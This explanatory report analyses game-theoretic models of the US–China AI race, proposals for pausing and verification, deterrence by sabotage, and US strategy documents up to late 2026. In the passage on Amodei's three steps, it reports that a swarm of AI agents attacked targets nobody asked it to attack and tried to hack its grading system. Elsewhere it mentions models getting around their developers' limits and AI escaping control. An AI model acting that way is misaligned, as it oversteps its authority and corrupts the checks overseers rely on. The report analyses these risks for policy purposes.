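| Both racing and restraint are equilibria | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not | Above 1 | Above 0.2 |

When safety research runs at half speed, two companies that both race gain an extra 0.5 in profit growth. If the risk is below 0.5, they would rather both race than both slow down. A leader that slows while its rival races gives up 1 in profit growth. If the risk is above 1, the leader gains from slowing for a while even if the rival never slows.

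In the middle range, each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one example, a leader that slowed down against a rival that never would received 0.3396 per unit of its current profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have received from racing, and that difference is enough to keep the race going.

Faster safety research, greater patience and an early start all favour restraint. If AI has already moved far beyond the threshold, the leader never pauses, because waiting for safety research to catch up would mean too much lost growth and continued danger.

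### What carries over from companies to states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. An American pause would reduce the danger in the same way as long as American AI was the most advanced. Governments have more at stake than profits, which should make them more willing to slow down.

But falling behind is much less serious in the model than it may be for a state. The trailing company earns less but stays in business, while a trailing country might fear subjugation. Both companies also know exactly where the safety threshold is, whereas no government has a way to measure it.

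The rival may also catch up during the leader's pause. In the worked example, that would lower the American chance of winning from 80 to 50 percent. If both countries then moved slowly enough to remove the risk of catastrophe, Americans' expected loss would be 0.15, slightly better than the 0.161 without a pause. If American risk fell to zero but Chinese risk stayed at 15 percent, the expected loss would be about 0.203. Giving up the whole lead therefore makes sense only if Chinese developers become much more careful once they catch up and the loss ratio is below about a third.

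### Restraint backed by a threat to race

Abraham and colleagues extend their one-shot game to many rounds. In each round, both countries choose between the baseline and the accelerated pace, and there is a fixed chance that one of them develops AGI, which ends the game. Until then, they earn returns from ordinary progress in AI. Under one possible strategy, a "grim trigger," both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good.

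With a shared cost of 1, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma because a country gains 1.6 by accelerating alone. In the repeated game, a country that accelerates first has a head start for only one round before its rival responds. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in that round, the head start is worth 0.16. The shared cost of 1 is still certain, because both countries keep accelerating until one of them gets AGI. If returns on the way to AGI are the same at either pace, both countries do better by holding back as long as the chance of AGI per round is below 62.5 percent.

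A round lasts as long as it takes a state to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. Suppose AGI has a 70 percent chance of arriving within a year. The threat of a response fails to deter the rival if a round lasts the full year, but works if a round lasts three months, because the chance of AGI arriving in each round is then about 26 percent.

The pact is easier to sustain if, before AGI arrives, careful development earns more than joint acceleration, and harder if a country that accelerates alone makes large profits in that period. A weakness of the model is that the chance of AGI per round stays the same even when both countries speed up. In reality, that chance would probably rise as the technology advanced, so a pact that held for years could fail near the end.

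In Root's sabotage game, competition gets worse when the game is repeated or when preemptive strikes or a sudden "wonder weapon" are added. So repetition doesn't guarantee restraint when a state can attack its rival as well as race it.

### What each side can see

A threat to race in return doesn't work if the other side can speed up in secret. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when a rival sees progress only after such a delay. If companies advance at half speed while doing safety research, one that secretly races for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work.

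In the middle range of risk, restraint is therefore possible only if delays are short. With the profit rates above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant risk, the longest delay that still allows restraint is about seven times as long at a risk of 0.9 as at 0.6. Restraint is possible however long the delay if the risk is high enough, but a low enough risk rules it out even with full openness.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, also study companies that cannot restart once they stop. They find that a higher risk makes such companies stop at a lower level of technology, provided each sees immediately when the other stops. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium.

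Faster news can also do harm when the companies distrust each other. In one example, a continued race would lead to disaster after one period on average, and each company thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival would ever stop. The outcome depends on how long a company takes, on average, to learn that the other has stopped:

- If it takes more than about 2.3 periods, both companies can stop on the same date, because waiting for proof is too dangerous.
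- If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops.
- If it takes less than 0.6 periods, a company can afford to stop first, because a willing rival will soon see this and follow.

Seeing how capable a rival is can affect a state differently from seeing that the rival has slowed down. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state chooses its precautions once, so it can't reward a rival's restraint. Learning that the rival is close behind can then only make the state more anxious, so openness about capabilities can be more dangerous than secrecy when a small lead is enough to win the race.

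The race for the atomic bomb shows how a contest can reach that point. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to build one. It conducted the first test even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

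Tan expects something similar with AGI. If monitoring showed that a rival was years from deployment, the leader could stop worrying about being beaten and give proper weight to the risk of catastrophe. Near the end of the race, the trailing state could learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose, and it might rush out an unsafe system.

### When better safety research leads to riskier choices

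States can also respond to safety research by taking more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gain technical knowledge at random and decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait. A state that deploys can use its most capable version or a weaker one that it understands better. Research that makes the most capable version safer may also lead a state to use it instead of the weaker one.

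The two-loss formula can reproduce this effect. Suppose American developers can deploy either a cautious system, with an own risk of 5 percent and an 80 percent chance of winning, or a bold one, with an own risk of 15 percent and a 90 percent chance of winning. If rival risk is 15 percent and the loss ratio is 0.3, the cautious system gives the lower expected loss, with an overall chance of catastrophe of 7 percent.

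If research then cuts the bold system's risk from 15 to 7 percent, the bold system becomes the better choice for Americans. Their expected loss falls from 0.121 to about 0.104 because Chinese dominance becomes less likely, even though the overall chance of catastrophe rises slightly, to 7.8 percent. If the research cut the bold system's risk to 5 percent instead, the overall chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 percent.

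At a loss ratio of 1, American developers would have deployed the bold system from the start, so the same research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 7.8 percent. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that safety research is more likely to reduce the overall danger between bitter rivals, because they are already taking the biggest risks.

They also find that a close race can be less dangerous than an uneven one. When rivalry is moderate, a state that is behind tends to wait, and the danger rises if it catches up. When rivalry is intense and the state behind is fairly capable, it gambles on an unsafe system because it has little chance of winning otherwise. In that case, the danger falls if it catches up.

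### Why the models disagree

As in the one-shot games, the results depend heavily on whether one side's restraint lowers the total risk. When a race unfolds over time, they also depend on whether the other side can see that restraint and respond to it.

| Model | Does one side's restraint lower the total risk? | Can the other side see it and respond? | Effect of a worse or likelier catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
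| Tan | No, the rival deploys at the same risk | No | None if the two sides are equally safe |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Yes, if the careful side wins | No | More caution |
| Abraham and colleagues, repeated game | No, one accelerating country brings the full cost | Yes, after one round | More restraint |
| Fudenberg and Koh on pausing | Yes, while the careful side leads | Yes, at once or after a delay | More restraint |

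Fear of a catastrophe can slow the race if either condition holds. Neither holds in Tan's basic model, so fear has no effect there. That model best fits the last days of a race, when two states are ready to deploy and neither has time to respond to the other. It fits less well while one state is clearly ahead and both have months or years to react.

The effect of American restraint on total risk depends on the size of the American lead. If Chinese developers are six months behind and don't slow down, an American pause can hold back the most advanced AI for about six months, or longer if much of China's progress comes from copying American models. After that, the most advanced system is Chinese, and further American restraint doesn't reduce the danger from it.

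Chinese officials would also have to see the pause. They can tell when an American company delays a release, but not whether it is still using the unreleased model to build the next one. American officials have the same difficulty with Chinese companies, so either government could mistake a real pause for secret development.

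## Measures that reduce both losses

Most of the safety measures considered so far reduce the chance of catastrophe but also the chance of winning. A few policies can reduce the risks of both catastrophe and a rival's dominance, although each can fail and some work against each other.

### Slowing down together

If two countries slow down equally, neither gains on the other, so the win probability stays the same while own risk and rival risk both fall. If an agreement halved both risks in the worked example, to 5 percent for American developers and 7.5 percent for Chinese ones, Americans' expected loss would fall from 0.161 to 0.1105. That reduction is more than twice as large as the one from the best version of the testing measure.

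States might cheat on an agreement to limit AI development. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide, so most verification proposals start with them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes limiting the computing power anyone may use for training. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for.

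The table shows how secret Chinese cheating would affect Americans, assuming that American developers make no progress under the agreement. Each month of cheating would then shorten their lead by a month.

| Situation | Own risk | Rival risk | Win probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10% | 15% | 80% | 0.161 |
| Both countries comply | 5% | 7.5% | 80% | 0.1105 |
| China cheats unseen for three months | 5% | 15% | 69% | 0.159 |
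| China cheats unseen for six months | 5% | 15% | 57% | 0.204 |

Inspectors would therefore have about three months to catch cheating before Americans were worse off than with no agreement, so verification would not have to be perfect. But if AI were already making Chinese research four times faster, inspectors would have only a few weeks. Counting chips also misses better algorithms, which let a laboratory do more with the chips it has declared. Scher and colleagues would ban some kinds of research for this reason, but such a ban is much harder to check than a limit on chips.

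### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions people use to justify a race to superintelligence also make the race a bad idea. The usual justification is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival that is about to lose has a strong reason to attack first. Losing control of a system that can defeat every army would also be disastrous, and racing leaves less time to learn how to control it. And whoever commands such a system in the winning country may no longer have to obey voters or courts.

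In the formula, believing in a decisive advantage raises R, which favours speed. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same belief should also raise own risk and rival risk, and should add two harms that the formula leaves out, war and abuse of power at home. They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, or coordination game, in which each would rather hold back if it could count on the other to do the same.

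This argument works well against people like Aschenbrenner, who expect superintelligence to overcome nuclear weapons within months. It works less well against someone who expects AI to bring a large but ordinary military advantage, since that wouldn't drive a rival to war. Such a person has less to fear from losing, though, so their case for racing is already weaker. The argument also doesn't cover the case where a government's rival is already racing. In a coordination game, the best reply to a racing rival is to race, so the conclusion depends on finding some way to establish trust.

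### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Fear of sabotage might restrain states that don't trust each other. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed this kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. Because each state expects this, none makes a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major AI powers are already in roughly this position, and want to make it more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities.

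If the threat works, nobody wins the race and citizens avoid both losses, but a failed threat can start a war. Suppose the threat has a 50 percent chance of stopping the race, and a war would be half as bad as an AI catastrophe. With an expected loss of 0.161 from racing, the threat is worth making only if it adds less than 16 percentage points to the chance of war. That limit would be lower if the war were worse than assumed, which could easily happen if two nuclear powers bombed each other's data centres.

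Critics doubt that the threat would work as intended. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that states can't reliably tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Satellites can spot a big data centre but not a new algorithm. A government might miss the signs and fail to deter its rival, or misread them and attack a project that posed no threat.

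*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, RAND, 2025) questions the comparison between sabotage and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a government using sabotage would have to strike first, over a research project, when people could disagree about whether the time had come. Chinese leaders might doubt that an American president would order such a strike, and they could spread their chips among many hidden sites so that no strike would stop them for long.

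The idea seems most useful as a description of a danger. A state that races for a decisive advantage should expect sabotage, whether or not anyone has adopted sabotage as a doctrine, and this risk lowers the value of racing. The idea is weak as a safety plan because it does nothing about AI systems that are dangerous but not yet advanced enough to provoke an attack.

### Export controls as a source of time

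Chip export controls slow the rival down, which makes it less likely to win the AI race. The leader can then use some of the extra lead time for safety.

Tighter controls might add three months to an American lead of 7.5 months. On the bell curve used earlier to estimate the effects of delay, this would raise the American win probability from 80 to 88 percent and reduce the expected loss from 0.161 to 0.136. American developers could instead spend the three months on safety, which would return their chance of winning to 80 percent. This would reduce the expected loss further if it lowered own risk from 10 percent to below about 6.9 percent. Without the controls, a three-month delay would have to lower own risk to about 5.3 percent to keep the expected loss from rising.

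Export controls don't require anyone to use the time they gain for safety work. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that sees the lead only as something to protect will treat every extra month as a wider margin over its rival. In that case, export controls reduce the loss from a rival's dominance but not the danger from the country's own developers.

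Controls can also fail if chips are smuggled or the rival learns to do without foreign ones. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, as China builds its own chip industry. He thinks that industry is probably many years behind. If he is wrong, the controls delay China less than their supporters expect, and they may have made Chinese leaders more suspicious of any American proposal to slow down.

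### Being able to withstand a rival's lead

A government can also try to make losing less harmful. Frelinger and Mueller call their version of this "AGI Rideout". It would toughen the AI industry and improve defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival would have little to gain by attacking, whoever was ahead. It does not aim to win the race or restrict its pace. The idea draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A familiar example is the missile submarine, which could survive a surprise attack and so made it less urgent for either side to fire first.

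The strategy mainly reduces R, along with the risk of war. If it lowered the loss ratio from 0.3 to 0.2, the expected loss in the worked example would fall from 0.161 to 0.144. The testing measure would then be worthwhile even if it lowered the probability of winning by up to 6.7 points, rather than 4.9. Some of the same work, such as repairing software that an escaped AI could exploit, would also limit the damage from a catastrophe.

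Rideout fails if the first state to build advanced AI gains an overwhelming advantage, because no defence prepared beforehand would hold. It also does little to prevent a loss of control in an American laboratory. And it conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, which needs every country's data centres to remain vulnerable. If American data centres could not be disrupted, Chinese leaders would lose their means of stopping an American bid for dominance and might act before the defences were finished. Mueller also co-wrote the RAND criticism of sabotage, so the difference between the two strategies is deliberate.

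### Amodei's three steps

People who agree that AI development should slow down disagree about what to do first. In September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps, which he thinks could overlap:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR's, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
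2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step is to bring in evaluators, because a promise to go slower means little if nobody can check it. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies, and evaluators have since started work there.

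Amodei changed his mind about speed because of AI's growing part in building its successors and an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In that incident, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

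But Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in his second essay. He fears that authoritarian states would get ahead and that people would go without AI's benefits. He also thinks that developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has already delayed some training.

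Embedded evaluators lower a country's own risk and should barely reduce its lead. They could still prove ineffective, because a company that invites evaluators in can also ignore them. The bank supervisors Amodei compares them to work for regulators and have legal authority. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race while preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei has since partly addressed these concerns by proposing a law that would make evaluators' access compulsory and let the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

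The second step could hinder the third. In November, reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States and nine other countries had reportedly signed. Spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles in AI, according to *外交部* ("Foreign Ministry"), by the business news service Yicai (2026). China might respond the same way to safety standards that democracies wrote without it.

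### The AI Futures Project's plan to pause first

According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The project's "Plan A" is one version of such a deal. American developers should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race whatever happens. Under this fallback, called "Plan B", they would go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

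The main reason is time. Amodei appears to think that good choices at home could make the risk very small. The project doubts that anyone will know with high confidence how to align a superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI's help. It expects the work to take years, longer than the American lead would last, so it wants an early agreement with China. A pause would also show Chinese leaders that the United States was serious.

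The two sides agree on a good deal. Lifland supports compulsory evaluators and waiting periods, and agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but expects endless disputes over which models are dangerous. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which doesn't require judging how dangerous a particular model is.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how dangerous each side thinks AI is. Suppose the United States pauses for three months to negotiate and loses three months of its lead. If the talks succeed, both countries' risk falls to 1 percent. If they fail, the race continues with a smaller American lead. The table shows how likely a deal must be for the pause to be worthwhile at a loss ratio of 0.3.

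| Risk of catastrophe without a deal | Chance of a deal needed, if there would be none without a pause | Chance needed, if it would be 20% without a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for American developers, 15% for Chinese | 35% | 55% |
| 40% for both | 5% | 26% |

Someone who accepts the first row should probably negotiate without pausing, since it is hard to believe that three months of American restraint would raise the chance of a deal from 20 to 55 percent. At a risk of 40 percent, the pause has to add only six percentage points, which is easy to believe. The calculation leaves out the benefit of safety work done during the pause, and it assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on copying American models. Correcting either would strengthen the case for pausing.

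There is little evidence about how Chinese leaders would respond to a pause by American companies, and they couldn't confirm from outside that the companies had paused. Evaluators inside the laboratories could tell them, if they trusted the evaluators. Putting evaluators there, which is Amodei's first step, would therefore make the AI Futures Project's pause more convincing, and it needn't take long.

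### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have started to talk about AI, but they haven't agreed to slow down. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

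Neither government announced a limit on development or any inspections. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

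An incident channel could still reduce the catastrophe loss a little. If a Chinese model escaped, an early warning would give American defenders time to prepare, and it might stop American officials from mistaking an accident for an attack. The channel would have almost no effect on the race, because it wouldn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November US–China AI dialogue discuss?"), the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian reported that the two sides had left specific questions for November because they had very little time in September. They would need to define what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a country that doesn't report one.

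It is unclear whether the US–China AI dialogue expected in November took place. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held a first dialogue during trade talks shortly before the September summit (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Both governments then promised another, which would take place in November according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. But on 24 November, Gilad Abiri's column in the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("The US–China AI dialogue: what to discuss next", 2026), still described the next round as due that month.

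Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Abiri wants the two governments to move on to what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, because incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong.

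## How US strategy documents weigh competition with China against safety

By the time Trump and Xi discussed AI in September 2026, the US government had been arguing for more than five years that the United States must stay ahead of China. Its strategy documents describe what Americans would gain from leading or lose if China led, and most also mention harm from AI that fails. None quantifies the loss from Chinese leadership or the harm from AI failures, so readers have to infer how the government weighs them from what each document orders, forbids and funds.

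### The National Security Commission on AI, 2021

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through its defence law for fiscal year 2019. Eric Schmidt chaired the 15-member commission of technologists, security professionals, business executives and academics. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* said that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era".

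NSCAI's final report warned that China could soon replace the United States as the world's AI leader, with serious consequences for American forces, according to TWZ's *U.S. 'Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete' With China On AI* (2021). NSCAI (2021) also described a "values competition" and called China's domestic use of AI a "chilling precedent" for anyone who cherishes liberty. But repression inside China is weak evidence of how a Chinese lead in AI would affect Americans.

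NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) discusses AI failure mostly in relation to weapons. It has a chapter on the risks of AI-enabled warfare and another on "justified confidence", which means having good reason to trust that a system will work as intended. The commissioners argued that safety helps a country compete, because commanders won't use unpredictable systems and the public won't support them. They also wanted Washington to affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. AI that escapes its developers' control played little part in their recommendations, which they wrote 20 months before the release of ChatGPT.

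NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* said the government was "not organizing or investing to win" and warned that fixing this would be expensive. The commission wanted Pentagon spending on AI to rise fivefold, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, less than half of what a fivefold rise would have produced.

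### Biden's national security memorandum, 2024

In October 2024, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), usually called NSM-25, set out to keep the American lead in AI, use AI for national security, and make it safe and trustworthy. Biden's economic adviser explained the first aim in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard* (Brainard, 2024), calling leadership in the most advanced models "vital for our national security in coming years". Biden also warned that losing the lead would erode safety and democratic norms around the world. He was, in effect, assuming that AI developed by a rival poses a greater risk than AI developed by the United States.

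NSM-25 gave the AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, the job of dealing with AI companies for the government. Mondaq's *The Biden Administration Issues National Security Memorandum on AI* notes that the institute was to offer companies voluntary tests of frontier models before and after release. The tests would cover whether a model could help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether it could behave maliciously on its own, which is close to loss of control.

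Biden also ordered an economic assessment of America's competitive advantage in AI, but gave officials no matching instruction to estimate how likely a catastrophe was or what it would cost.

The spending law that Congress passed in March 2024 allowed up to $10 million for setting up the AI Safety Institute, while the Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI for the same year. Some of the Pentagon's money pays for testing, so the comparison somewhat overstates the gap. But the institute's allowance was also small compared with Shulman and Thornley's programme, which would spend up to $10 billion on AI safety over a decade, or about $1 billion a year, 100 times the allowance.

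According to Transformer, senior Biden officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. People with those beliefs should use a high loss ratio, yet these officials imposed more safety duties than their successors did in 2025. These positions are consistent because voluntary testing barely reduces the US lead.

### The turn to dominance in 2025

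Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, excerpted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. The new order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write a plan. It says this dominance is meant to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, but describes no danger from AI itself.

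*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* appeared in July 2025. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) quotes its claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and its call to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". The plan predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. By that reasoning, losing the race would mostly mean lost markets and a weaker military position, not foreign rule.

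Other documents from the same period fit this reading. The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an order signed that month, seeks worldwide adoption of American AI. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. Someone who agrees with Krishnan has less reason to fear losing control of AI or China gaining a decisive advantage.

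Still, the Action Plan supports research on how AI systems work inside and how to control them, along with government tests for dangerous abilities. It gives a reason close to NSCAI's, that nobody can fully explain why a model produces a given output, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan treats safety rules as a hindrance to competition and safety research as a way to compete better, but it sets no budget for that research.

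The plan's language may also have affected Chinese safety policy. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said the line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but if it is typical, the plan increased the risk from Chinese AI, which is a loss to Americans too.

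By the end of 2025, it had become standard to describe AI development as a race. Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) reproduces a November order on AI for science that describes "a race for global technology dominance". The *National Security Strategy* published in December calls for American technology and standards to "drive the world forward", especially in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It also lists AI among the technologies that will decide future military power. It does not discuss losing control of AI or make any agency responsible for preventing it.

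Trump also signed an order that month against state AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the problem as "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". Alexander estimates that the main state safety laws shorten the American lead by only days. Fifty different laws could shorten it more, which is a reason to want one federal law rather than none.

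### The orders of June 2026

By mid-2026 the administration had more reason to worry about AI failures. Models were getting around the limits their developers set, and Anthropic had revealed how good Claude Mythos was at finding software flaws. Klare thinks these events, together with a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, led to two directives that were more cautious.

Trump signed the first on 2 June. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits the American lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but also says that advanced AI creates new security problems. It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for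 up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this scheme to create compulsory licensing.

Giving officials 30 days of access to a new model would reduce the US lead much less than a 30-day waiting period would, because the company can keep using the model for research while officials test it. For the same reason, the scheme gives little protection against a model that does harm inside the company. It also selects models by their hacking ability, so it would miss a model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking.

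The second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), replaced Biden's memorandum three days later. It promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" and accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. It also requires military and intelligence agencies' AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary, which is almost exactly what people lack after a loss of control.

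These duties cover only the systems that the agencies use, not unreleased models in a company's laboratory, where a catastrophe may be more likely to begin. The agencies must also prioritize research on controllability, but "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the memorandum provides no money for it.

NSPM-11 could make it harder to stop a military AI system that is misbehaving. It requires the agencies to ensure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system the military depends on without government approval. This protects soldiers if a supplier changes its mind. But the developer may be the first to notice that a model is misbehaving, and it would have to persuade officials before it could switch the model off.

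Commentators disagreed about what NSPM-11 meant. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from governance to fast adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Klare saw more caution in the memorandum. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison, since NSPM-11 puts more weight on speed than Biden's memorandum did and more on testing than Trump's 2025 orders.

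### Officials' replies to the calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Trump rejected calls to slow down AI. After Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, Altman and Musk supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears overblown. Trump wrote on Truth Social that the existential threat was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). At the United Nations on 22 September, he compared people who fear AI to people who had warned about global warming, and said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution".

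Trump did promise some oversight. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he said the Department of Justice would watch AI closely and that the country would lead "safely and responsibly". Prosecutors can deter companies from breaking the law, but they usually act after the harm is done, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

The next day, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that he cited American work on model testing, cybersecurity and law enforcement. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump was still resisting such cooperation in early October, despite progress at his summit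 with Xi.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had earlier made the best argument for treating competition as a form of safety, writing on X that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". If Chinese developers are much more likely to lose control of AI, an American win prevents catastrophes. In the worked example, though, the gap between the American risk of 10 percent and the Chinese risk of 15 percent accounts for only about a sixth of the value of winning. Bessent's argument is also no reason to leave the American risk at 10 percent.

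Believing that the danger is a hoax justifies rejecting safety rules only if the danger is extremely small. At a loss ratio of 0.3, three days of lead are worth about as much as eliminating an own risk of 0.1 percent. If own risk is above 0.1 percent, a testing law that shortens the lead by three days and removes the whole risk is worth having. If the main loss from a Chinese lead is lost markets, as in the Action Plan, the ratio is probably below 0.05 and the threshold falls to about 0.02 percent. An official could still object that testing doesn't work or that a light rule will grow into a heavy one, and these objections are much easier to defend than near-certainty that AI is safe.

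The administration has not always behaved as if the threat were a hoax. It stalled the release of Mythos, as Roytburg notes, and that step was stronger than anything in its written policy. On 4 December, Trump said of superintelligence that "sometimes it might be too super" and "we have to be a little bit careful with that" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

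### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump signed a safety accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for frontier models:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including dangers from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
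2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The first layer directly covers misaligned AI, which no earlier Trump document did for models still in training. But the accord adds no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

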